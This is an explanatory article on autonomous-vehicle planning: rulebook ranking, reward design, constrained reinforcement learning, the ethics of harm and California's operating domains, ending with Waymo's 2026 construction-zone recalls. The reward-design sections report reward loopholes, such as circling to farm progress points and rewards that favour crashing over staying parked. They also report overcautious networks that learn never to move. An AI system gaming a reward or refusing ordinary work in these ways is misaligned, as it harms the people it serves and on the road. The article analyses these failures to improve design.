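Many planners add up weighted penalties instead, because one optimisation is faster than several. Engineers often try to imitate a ranking with widely separated weights, such as 1,000 for safety, 100 for traffic law and 10 for comfort.

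No fixed set of weights can reproduce every comparison in a ranking of rules. Suppose the higher rule has a weight of 1,000 and the lower one a weight of 1. A plan that breaks the higher rule by 0.001 less and the lower rule by 2 more removes one penalty point and adds two, so it scores worse on the weighted sum even though it is better under the ranking. If the weight is raised to a million, the same problem occurs with smaller differences. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) cites an older and more general result that no single score of any kind can represent a lexicographic order over two or more continuous quantities.

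However, a planner only needs the weighted sum and the ranking to agree on the best plan. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) shows when they do in convex problems, where blending two permitted plans always gives another permitted plan and any locally best plan is also the best overall. Whether they agree depends on how the penalty grows.

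Suppose a car gains 2 points for each metre it creeps past a stop line. If the penalty is w points per metre, the car scores highest by stopping at the line whenever w is above 2, and raising w further changes nothing. If the penalty is instead w times the square of the distance x, the total 2x − wx² is greatest at x = 1/w. The car then stops 10 centimetres over the line when w is 10 and 1 centimetre over when w is 100. It never stops exactly at the line, however large w is, because the squared penalty for a very small breach is less than the points gained.

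The same distinction holds for whole rulebooks. With linear penalties, finite weights that reproduce the ranking exactly can exist, and a standard calculation finds them. With squared penalties, no finite weights do so if the best plan only just keeps a rule that the car would gain by breaking.

The calculated weights were quite different from the customary ones. Hajieghrary and colleagues used a simulated rulebook with three tiers, for safety, law and comfort. In nine of the eleven scenario types for which they found usable weights, the three weights were roughly equal or in a ratio of about 2 to 1 to 1. In an audit of the customary weights, comfort needed a weight of at least 89 in two scenario types but had only 10, so the ordinary performance term, which rewards keeping to the desired speed, could outweigh it.

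Good weights stop being valid almost at once. In one simulated drive behind a slow vehicle, only 9 of 82 sets of weights were still valid a tenth of a second later, and none lasted longer than 0.3 seconds. The required weights keep changing because the rules that restrict the car at any moment change as traffic moves.

The calculated weights brought the planner closer to the exact ranking. With these weights, 46% of the episodes in which the planner broke a legal rule matched an episode under the exact cascade, compared with 23% for the customary weights. These percentages measure agreement with the cascade, not safety, and the overall comparison between the two sets of weights was inconclusive. Neither prototype was fast enough for a car, since a weighted decision took a median of 1.14 seconds and the cascade took 10.85.

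In a separate comparison, the cascade did better than an older planner without tiers in 12 of 16 scenarios, mostly by reducing overlaps between vehicles, but comfort violations rose by a median of 596%. This is how a lexicographic order should work, since it allows any amount of discomfort to reduce a breach of a higher-ranked rule. Passengers might not agree with those priorities.

Optimising one rule at a time can also leave the planner stuck on a poor plan, because it settles the higher rules without considering the effect on the lower ones. Penlington and colleagues instead keep all the rules in one weighted sum and gradually shrink the lower rules' weights during the search. In their test, a vehicle cut in front of the car and braked for a traffic jam while the lane to the left was free. The rule-by-rule planner stayed in the jam in all 15 variants. Their planner changed lanes in 14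 and found the better plan under the rulebook in 13. In one of the other two, it briefly broke the speed limit, and in the other, the vehicle cutting in pushed it onto the shoulder.

### A rulebook planner that runs in real time

In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave up exact ranking for faster planning. Their planner groups nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. Penalties for breaking the rules are squared, and the tiers have weights of 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1 respectively. Limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints. All other constraints, including collision avoidance, are soft, so the planner favours the higher tiers but does not guarantee their priority.

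The planner looks three seconds ahead and replans ten times a second. The median planning time was 28 milliseconds, but the slowest case took 5.74 seconds. A limit of 90 milliseconds, after which the optimiser returns the best plan it has found, cut the slowest case to 104 milliseconds. About 12% of decisions hit the limit. An unfinished plan may describe a movement that the car can't physically make, so the software runs the chosen controls through a model of the car before using them.

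Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the planner on 150 simulated scenes based on real traffic. It complied with the safety and traffic rules 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human driver and about 92% for two simpler planners. These percentages count moments when a rule doesn't apply as compliance, so they are a weak measure of absolute safety. The planner also took guidance from the human's recorded route, and it did worse than the human on some rules, including staying on the drivable surface and keeping to the speed limit. The planner had no separate term for 12 of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks.

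Ranking the rules in tiers improved compliance. When the researchers gave all four tiers the same weight, the shortfall from the human's compliance grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising every weight to 100 million increased the shortfall to 1.03 points, so the improvement came from the order of the tiers rather than the size of the penalties.

The finding that nearly equal weights usually suffice concerned linear penalties, so it does not necessarily conflict with this result. Squared penalties with equal weights tend to split an unavoidable breach between safety and comfort, because two small breaches are penalized less than one large one. Widely separated weights shift most of the breach to comfort. The two studies also used different simulators and measures, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference.

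### Who sets the order

Some choices about how to rank rules are plainly ethical. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car could not avoid a crash. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. A rulebook can express Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) by giving priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault. With that ranking, the car stayed in its lane and crashed at a higher speed.

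Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulators, rather than engineers, should make this choice by setting the rules and priorities for safety and liability after public debate. Because the order can be incomplete, a regulator can fix a few priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. Manufacturers can then rank rules that the regulator left unranked, merge rules of equal rank into one score, or add new rules at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these steps reverses a preference fixed by the original rulebook.

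Much is still unsettled. Their cars used about 15 rules in a limited area, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They would arrange these in about a dozen priority groups and consider everything below human safety open to discussion.

The right order may also depend on the vehicle and its task. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above road rules and drive briefly against the traffic. It also proposes learning the order from people's choices between pairs of trajectories, by swapping the priorities of rule groups whenever the new order fits those choices better. The result would reflect the preferences of the people sampled, but wouldn't give those preferences legal authority.

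### Turning traffic law into logic

Before software can rank a traffic law, someone has to turn it into a condition that a computer can check. Researchers often use temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. A stop-sign rule, for example, can require the car to stop in front of the sign for at least one second before moving on.

Exceptions are harder. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke in which the basic rule forbids crossing a solid line and a second layer permits it to pass a stalled vehicle with caution. Roughly, the combined rule is:

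always (crossing the line → a stalled vehicle is ahead and the car is passing with caution)

Under a written exception, a car that passes the stalled van properly has broken no rule, whereas under a ranking it has broken the solid-line rule to follow a higher one, and its record should show both the breach and the reason. The exception is closer to how a lawyer would describe the event, but somebody has to foresee each case, while a ranking also covers conflicts that nobody wrote down.

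Both approaches depend on words that the law leaves to judgement. "With caution" has to be defined in numbers, perhaps as a maximum speed and a minimum view of the oncoming lane. "Stalled" has to exclude a van waiting in a queue at a red light, or the exception will let the robotaxi overtake the whole queue on the wrong side of the road.

A police officer who waves traffic through a red light creates a harder version of the same problem. A rule that the officer outranks the signal is easy to write, but to follow it the car must recognise that the person is an officer and not a construction worker or a pedestrian hailing a taxi, that the gesture means "go", and that it is meant for this car and not the one beside it. A mistake on any of these points can send the car through a red light into crossing traffic. Ranking the signal higher avoids that risk, but the car then disobeys real officers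 and may block an ambulance. The safer order depends partly on how often the car misreads people, so it can't be determined from legal texts alone.

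## Designing what the car tries to achieve

The objective determines which permitted plan the car chooses and how much danger it accepts where a rule is soft or missing. Planning software usually minimises a cost, while reinforcement learning maximises a reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that a cost is a reward with a minus sign, so designers can make the same mistakes with either.

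### What a driving objective contains

*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a fairly typical hand-written reward:

R = β_d × progress + β_s × (v / v_max) − β_c × (|y| / w) + outcome

At every time step, the car earns points for the distance it has covered along the lane and for its speed v as a share of 80 km/h. It loses points for being y metres from the centre of a lane w metres wide. The outcome term applies only at the end, when the car gets a bonus for finishing the route or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. The researchers choose the weights β.

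Comfort and clearance need their own terms in the objective. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) penalises large or sudden control inputs, and one of its comparison methods also penalises closeness to other vehicles, at a rate that triples when the gap becomes very small. Legality is harder to score because, as Knox and colleagues note, the penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, time lost in court and even prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. Comfort also depends on more than acceleration, since late braking can frighten a passenger even when it is perfectly safe. They also list fuel, wear on the car, pollution and the effects on people outside it. If an objective omits one of these, the car will sacrifice it for the smallest gain in anything the objective includes.

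Engineers can avoid writing a reward by training the network to copy human drivers, with the objective of minimizing the difference between its trajectory and the human's. They can also use software to infer a reward from recorded driving or from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. Knox and colleagues see no way to fully evaluate an inferred reward unless somebody already knows the right one.

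In reinforcement learning, the car's network learns behavior that earns reward in simulation, before the car reaches the road. The network keeps that behavior but may never calculate the reward while driving, so changing the penalty for a crash usually means training the network again.

### Why a trip is a bounded goal

Researchers normally treat a taxi trip as an episode that ends when the car arrives or crashes, and the score is the sum of the rewards up to that point. After arrival, the car can gain no more reward. Money, computing power or control over other vehicles would not raise the score, so even a very capable planner would have little reason to pursue them.

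The planner also plans only a short way ahead. The real-time rulebook planner of Hajieghrary and colleagues covers the next three seconds. Reinforcement learning covers the whole trip, but it usually multiplies each reward by a discount factor once for every step before the reward arrives. With a factor of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a point earned in ten seconds counts as 0.37 now, and one earned in a minute counts as 0.002.

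A planner that ignores everything beyond a short horizon could react too late to a stationary lorry. At 30 metres per second, three seconds of driving covers 90 metres, but a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 112 metres to stop. Engineers can prevent such late reactions with a distance rule, or by accepting only plans that leave the car able to stop safely.

A badly written reward can also remove the bound. If the car earns points for moving toward its destination and loses none for moving away, it can keep collecting points by driving in circles and never arrive. Knox and colleagues describe this as a common loophole. One remedy is to score progress as a share of the route, so that the car loses points when it drives away from the destination and its total never exceeds 1.

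That score is also flawed. Suppose one robotaxi always stops exactly halfway through each trip, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average half a point per trip, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second.

A car can still take risks on the way even if its goal is perfectly bounded, because the benefit of arriving and the penalty for hitting someone are both finite.

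### How a finite penalty permits crashes

Suppose that a crash costs C points and that pulling out into a small gap gains g points by saving time. If pulling out adds a probability p of crashing, a planner that maximises its expected score will do it whenever

p × C < g, or p < g / C

With a crash penalty of 10,000 points and a gain of 0.5 points, the planner accepts any crash risk below 1 in 20,000. If it made a million such choices, each just under that threshold, it would crash about 50 times even with the software working as designed.

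Raising the penalty to a million points would cut the 50 crashes to one every two million choices, but very large penalties make learning unstable. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) considers trips that score between −1 and 1 unless they end in an accident, which scores −r. If accidents happen with probability p, r must be well above 1/p to discourage them reliably, and the variance of the score grows with p × r².

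If 1 in 100,000 trips ends in an accident and the penalty for an accident is a million points, the standard deviation of the score per trip is about 3,200 points. The learning software would need around 10 million simulated trips to estimate the average score to within about a point. Most small batches would contain no accident, and a batch with one would have an extremely low average score. The paper therefore places the hard constraints outside the learned part of the system, in a trajectory planner that engineers write by hand.

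Heavy penalties can also stop the car from driving. In *DriveMind*'s (2025) comparisons, networks that received only collision penalties learned to stay almost still. Another reward function, dominated by large safety penalties, produced comfortable but often overcautious driving.

### The crash rates that published rewards would tolerate

Knox and colleagues examined rewards from 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. Only one of those ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so the researchers wrote to the other teams. Of the eight checks they developed, the most revealing compares staying parked with driving well for half the route and then crashing. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the trip that ended in a crash a higher score.

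To find out how much risk a reward tolerates, Knox and colleagues added a third trip, in which the car arrives safely. They then calculated the share of successful trips at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. The *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* reward, which was not in their sample, makes a simple example. It gives 100 points for arrival and −50 for a collision. Ignoring its other terms and giving a parked car zero, driving breaks even at a success rate q where

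100q − 50(1 − q) = 0

The car would do as well by driving as by staying parked even if it completed only one trip in three and crashed on the other two. If each crash happened halfway along the route, the car would crash on average once per route length driven, or once every 10 kilometres on a 10-kilometre route.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the ordinary rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

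These figures are thresholds, and a trained car could crash much less often than they allow, because avoiding a crash still earns more points. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, and the sample contained research papers rather than the private objectives of robotaxi companies. Even so, developers can't use a score that favours crashing over staying parked to judge whether a car is ready for the road.

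Thirteen of the 19 rewards encouraged behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the lane centre, as well as good results. Researchers call this reward shaping and use it to speed up learning. It can backfire. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that a bonus for staying near the centre, combined with safety rewards, can keep a car behind slow traffic indefinitely.

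All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. The final reward weights may therefore suit only the learning algorithm and test roads that the team used.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money instead. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth $18 an hour, saving ten seconds is worth 5 cents, which would justify a risk of death below about 1 in 230 million. The car would still trade lives for time, but people could look up the rate and dispute it.

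A large crash penalty early in training may teach the car never to move, which is a practical reason for lenient penalties. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

### What later work has changed

Designers still usually add all of a car's goals into one number. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticised driving rewards for this and for ignoring context, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the practice continued.

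Some newer rewards account for danger before a collision. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), the collision rate in the densest simulated traffic fell from 61.9% with the simplest reward to 38.8% with one that included a full set of risk terms.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, kept the objectives separate during learning. Their network predicts a range of future scores for each objective. It discards actions that do clearly worse on safety, then compares the rest on risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, in that order, treating small differences as ties. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, its collision rate was 18% at the lowest traffic density and 35% at the highest, compared with 25% and 54% for a network trained on a weighted sum of the objectives.

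These are large improvements, but a car that crashes at a third of busy junctions is far too dangerous for public roads. The experiments show that the form of the reward matters when researchers hold the rest of the system fixed, but they provide little evidence about the crash rate of a commercial system with far more training and separate safety checks.

### Capping the danger instead of pricing it

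Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed penalty with a limit. Designers count danger separately from reward, for example as one unit of cost for each collision or each second spent too close to another vehicle. In the notation of *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the software looks for the driving policy π that

maximises J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

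J is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost and d the limit. The usual method turns the limit into a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and gives each policy the score

J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty weight and adjusting that weight. The weight rises while the penalized quantity is over its limit and falls while it is under.

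An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a fast policy, with a reward of 90 and a cost of 12, to a cautious one, with a reward of 70 and a cost of 5. The limit on cost is 8. Each policy's score is its reward minus λ times the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit, which gives 90 − 4λ for the fast policy and 70 + 3λ for the cautious one. When λ is zero, the fast policy scores higher, but it exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes about 2.9, the cautious policy scores higher. Instead of guessing the right penalty, designers choose an acceptable amount of danger, which is easier to debate in public than a number of penalty points.

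However, the limit applies only to the average cost. Suppose the car uses the fast policy on three trips out of seven and the cautious one on the other four. Its average cost is exactly 8, which satisfies the constraint, and its average reward is 78.6, which is higher than if it drove cautiously on every trip. But the fast trips go 50% over the limit, so a hard rule that applied to each trip would forbid this mixture.

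*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a car can also violate a constraint at particular moments within a trip while its total stays below the threshold. For example, it could keep a safe distance from a cyclist for nine seconds and endanger them in the tenth. In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) conclude that methods based on expected cost leave the probability of unsafe states too high for driving, and they add a short-term constraint to the long-term one.

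If the limit is set to zero, λ keeps rising as long as some training trips end in a collision, which brings back the enormous penalties that destabilise learning. Even when λ eventually settles, the car may have broken the limit many times in training, which is tolerable in a simulator but not on a street.

A limit on the average suits quantities such as energy use or delay, where a good trip offsets a bad one. For collisions, designers need something that works moment by moment. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes two options. One gives λ a different value in each situation, so that danger can be penalized more heavily beside a school than on an empty road. The other adds a safety layer after the network to correct unsafe commands, much as a control barrier function does.

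The safety layer uses a learned approximation to predict how dangerous each command is, so it can let a dangerous one through when the approximation is wrong. The network also has to learn from the corrected command, because learning from its own proposal would lead it to associate the dangerous command with the safe result that followed.

### Copying people and practising against copies

When a network learns to drive by imitating people, designers do not have to decide how much each outcome matters. But the training rewards the network for matching a human driver, not for driving safely. Straying half a metre from the human's path can count the same on an empty road as beside a cyclist. The network can also score well overall while handling emergencies badly, because the recordings contain few of them.

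*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows a planner trained by imitation that did not respond properly when a vehicle ahead slowed and stopped, because its training had included too few of the moments before a stop. A version trained through self-play slowed early and then steered around the stopped vehicle.

In self-play, many copies of a driving policy share a simulated road, and each learns from its own rewards. The researchers used a policy trained this way to teach the end-to-end planner. As the planner drove in simulation, the policy supplied the right action for each situation, including those that followed the planner's own mistakes. On a test with realistic images, this planner scored 14.6 points higher than one that only copied recorded driving. On a different benchmark, the best overall score went to a version trained on data that its developers had selected for high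 scores on that benchmark.

Imitation can also reproduce the teacher's faults, and a smoothness limit that makes no exception for emergencies can make the car more dangerous than its teacher. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) used a toy car that imitated an expert driver who hit pedestrians in 18% of tests. With a limit on acceleration alone, the collision rate rose to 31%. A second constraint required the car to brake for visible pedestrians. The two conflict when the car sees someone late, because stopping in time requires harder braking than the limit allows. The collision rate was 14% when the constraints had equal priority and zero when braking for pedestrians had priority.

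A policy trained by self-play in the Gigaflow simulator drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with different software, as a step towards driving in Tartu, Estonia. Its models did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

Even 3 million kilometres of self-play would not show that a car can drive safely among people, because the copies of the driving policy learn together and can develop habits that no human driver shares. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, since a policy that maximises reward may be unpredictable to the people around it. The paper adds a reward for driving as a model of human behaviour would, which brings imitation back as one term in the objective.

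### Minimising harm and refusing to do harm

All these objectives add up harm regardless of who or what caused it. Philosophers disagree about whether they should. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that a driverless car is not a moral agent and is closer to a natural disaster than to a person. In their view, only the results of its behaviour can be good or bad, so the best outcome would be for it to minimise harm. But they don't conclude that engineers may build such a car, because designing a machine that will kill someone looks much like killing that person.

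In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard argues that a driverless car's behaviour should fall under a constraint against doing harm, which is harder to justify than allowing harm. In the main example, the car is rushing a passenger to hospital along a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped ahead. The passenger will die from the delay if the car stops, but the car will crush the pedestrian if it continues. If there were two dying passengers, a car that minimised deaths would drive on. Woollard holds that it must still stop, and that the pedestrian's protection against being harmed best explains why.

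This verdict rests on a general argument about what it means for a body to belong to someone. My body isn't really mine if others may crush it whenever that helps them, which supports the constraint against doing harm. It also isn't mine if I must sacrifice it whenever that helps others, which supports a permission to allow harm.

A car has no body of its own in this sense, so the permission largely disappears when nobody is inside. Regulators could reasonably require an empty robotaxi to block a skidding vehicle heading for a crowd. If a passenger is on board, the same manoeuvre puts that person's body at risk. On this view, the right objective for the car depends partly on whether anyone is inside.

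In *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, Königs (2022) gives a reason to distrust verdicts about single cases. Most people say it is wrong to push a heavy man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, but permissible to drop him through a trapdoor by pulling a switch. No plausible moral principle separates the two, so Königs concludes that such intuitions are unreliable and that car designers should use more general judgements, such as that fewer deaths are better than more and that people in cars must not shift their risks onto pedestrians and cyclists.

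This reply weakens the hospital example more than the argument about bodies, which is general. It also doesn't establish that cars should simply minimise harm. Königs counts the difference between doing and allowing harm among the principles that ethicists still dispute, and the judgement about shifting risks would also favour the trapped pedestrian.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects to trolley-style examples in general. A driverless car makes a long series of choices under uncertainty, not one choice with known results, so Roff would rather examine the objectives that engineers select. Uncertainty also complicates Woollard's constraint. Every trip carries some chance of running someone over, so a car that could never take that chance could not drive at all. Engineers who adopt the constraint would still have to decide how probable the harm must be before the car has to stop.

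## Limits on roads, weather and speed

Designers can use the operational design domain (ODD) to keep the car out of situations they don't trust any rule or objective to handle. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) quotes California's legal definition of the ODD, which covers geographic area, type of road, speed range, weather, time of day and "other domain constraints".

### Writing the domain down

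Phrases such as "light rain" can mean different things to different companies. In 2020 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published a lexicon for developers to share. The international standard ISO 34503, published in 2023, arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy with three main branches. Scenery covers roads, junctions, bridges, tunnels and temporary structures such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light and airborne dust or smoke. Dynamic elements are surrounding traffic and the car's own speed.

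A developer sets a value or range for each entry in each branch, so that "light rain" might become "up to 2.5 millimetres an hour". Many entries depend on each other. A car may cope with heavy rain at 25 miles per hour but fail at 65, so the domain might allow freeways only when rainfall is below a set rate. Five types of road, four grades of weather, three speed bands and day or night already make 120 combinations, and the developer needs evidence for every combination it permits.

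The document also needs a default for conditions it doesn't mention. If they are permitted by default, the car is allowed to drive into roadworks when the domain leaves them out. If they are forbidden, the car should stop for anything unlisted, even something harmless like a street decorated for a festival.

### Waymo's domain in California

Waymo's letter, dated 28 January 2026, went to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services. It sets out the domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved two months earlier:

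| Condition | What the domain includes |
|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots, driveways |
| Speed | Roads with any speed limit |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless trips when snow or ice has built up widely on the road |
| Time | All hours of the day and night |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego |

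The permitted driving domain is very wide. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) describes the state's first permit for testing with nobody at the wheel, which covered a mapped area, roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, and fog and light rain. By 2026, the domain excluded only widespread snow and ice by name. It does not list roadworks, floodwater or police directing traffic.

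Within this approved domain, Waymo sets tighter limits, which it calls dynamic operating parameters. It can change them for some or all of its cars, for example at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather. On a given day, the cars may therefore be much more restricted than the permit requires.

### Enforcing a boundary or a speed cap

Software can store a map boundary, or geofence, as a list of permitted road segments. The ride-hailing app then rejects destinations outside the boundary, and the routing software searches only the permitted segments for the quickest route. Engineers can also exclude all freeways by removing every segment labeled as a freeway from the list.

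The check needs only the car's position and a correct map, so it still works when the car fails to recognise something in the road. But it can conflict with other instructions. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if police divert a robotaxi onto a highway where it isn't allowed to go. The car would have to disobey the police or leave its domain.

Under rules that California approved in April 2026, emergency officials can also impose temporary boundaries. They send a company an electronic request, and its fleet must leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 0.8 miles in that time, so it could still drive through the scene of a small fire.

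A robotaxi that kept to 40 mph on a clear 65 mph freeway would be a hazard to the traffic behind it, so it makes more sense to keep the car off that road than to cap its speed there. A cap works better in bad weather, because other drivers slow down too. Waymo gives this reason for having its cars drive more slowly as fog thickens or rain gets heavier.

One way to set a weather cap is to require that the car can always stop within the distance s at which it reliably detects a stationary object. With response time ρ and braking b, the condition is

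vρ + v²/2b ≤ s

A vehicle that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² can travel at up to about 59 miles per hour and still stop within a detection range of 100 metres. If fog cuts the range to 50 metres, the maximum speed falls to 40 miles per hour, and at 25 metres it falls to 27. Rain can reduce both detection range and braking. If braking falls to 3 m/s² on a wet road, a range of 50 metres allows only 36 miles per hour.

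### Conditions that no map shows

A car can estimate much of the weather from its own sensors. Its lidar picks up raindrops, and how far away the sensors can detect buildings on the stored map indicates how thick the fog is. Slipping wheels suggest ice. Fleet staff can add forecasts and local warnings, then tighten the limits before the cars reach bad weather. After one of its cars drove into floodwater, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA.

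A closed lane is harder to detect than rain because no single measurement identifies it. The car may detect cones, a sign, a parked lorry and flashing lights, but these also appear beside open lanes, so it has to infer whether the lane is closed. Road agencies announce many closures in advance, and a company can remove those segments from its map for the night. This works only if the company receives the announcement and the road crew keeps to the plan. For all other closures, the limit depends on the car recognising that the lane is closed.

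A more sensitive monitor also raises more false alarms. Suppose that one freeway trip in 1,000 meets a closure, and that the monitor catches 99% of closures but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other trips. In a million trips, it would catch 990 closures, miss 10 and raise 9,990 false alarms. About ten of every eleven alarms would be false. If the car stopped in a live freeway lane each time, the monitor could do more harm than good. Slowing down is a less harmful response to a possible closure than stopping there.

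### How a company widens its domain

In California, a company must test its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy them. The minimum in each phase is 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). A car could drive 50,000 miles and meet some hazards only a few times. If trips average 10 miles and one in 1,000 meets a road closure, it would meet about five closures in that distance.

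The DMV then approves the domain, and the CPUC approves the plan for keeping passengers safe. If a company intends a change that would materially affect that plan, it should submit a new version, which anyone may protest within 20 days. A single approval can greatly expand the domain, as the DMV's did on 21 November 2025. Until then, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo could drive on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and mainly within the city limits of Los Angeles.

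Waymo doesn't always use a permission immediately. Its permitted domain already included freeways in March 2025, but it first offered freeway rides to passengers in California that November (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). It also runs its own validation before removing the driver in a new area. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes an expansion process of closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads.

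The federal regulator, NHTSA, does not approve domains in advance but deals with safety defects afterwards, mainly through recalls. A robotaxi recall is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy. The remedy is often a software update, and the cars can stay in service.

### Whether the details should be public

California publishes Waymo's operating domain, but outsiders can't tell from it which tighter limits apply at any given time. In January 2022, Waymo sued the DMV to keep parts of its permit application secret, including details of how its cars handle certain conditions and when they would hand control back to a person. A Sacramento court granted Waymo an injunction the next month.

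Waymo argued that these details are trade secrets. A competitor that knew exactly which junctions or weather Waymo avoids could save years of testing. Secrecy may also make companies franker with the regulator. Publishing the details could encourage vagueness, because a company that listed forty precise exclusions might look less capable than one that wrote "all roads".

However, residents share the road with these cars without having agreed to, and fire crews need to know what a robotaxi will do at an emergency. Outside researchers can't interpret a crash rate properly unless they know which roads and weather the company left out. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that people accept technology more readily when they understand its limitations.

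One compromise is to give the details to the regulator in confidence. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes draft rules that would have required companies to submit safety cases and let the DMV consult outside experts about them. Confidential review meets most of the commercial objection, but the public then has to trust the reviewers. The argument is stronger for publishing exclusions that affect other people's safety, such as roadworks the cars can't handle, than for publishing the methods behind them. Waymo's recall filings already disclose some of these exclusions, though only after something has gone wrong.

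### Robotaxis in freeway construction zones

The most detailed public account of a domain failing is in a recall that Waymo filed in June 2026 and updated in July. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the fleet's awareness of closures had been improved.

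On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. When Waymo first filed the recall with NHTSA on 17 June, the software fix was still unfinished, and the freeway restriction kept the cars out of construction zones.

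Waymo gave two possible causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car could recognise the cones correctly and still drive between them to avoid another hazard.

The remedy addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and gave remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered one. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and all the driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return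 of the service in late July.

### November's order and recalls

The remedy did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the later recall documents that Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The spring filing lists 13 entries in April and May. Without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, we cannot tell whether the new software made such events rarer.

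California's regulators focused on three cars that entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Sataua dates this to 5 November, but two other sources suggest 9 November. Rivers reports three incidents on that date, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, says it happened "last week".

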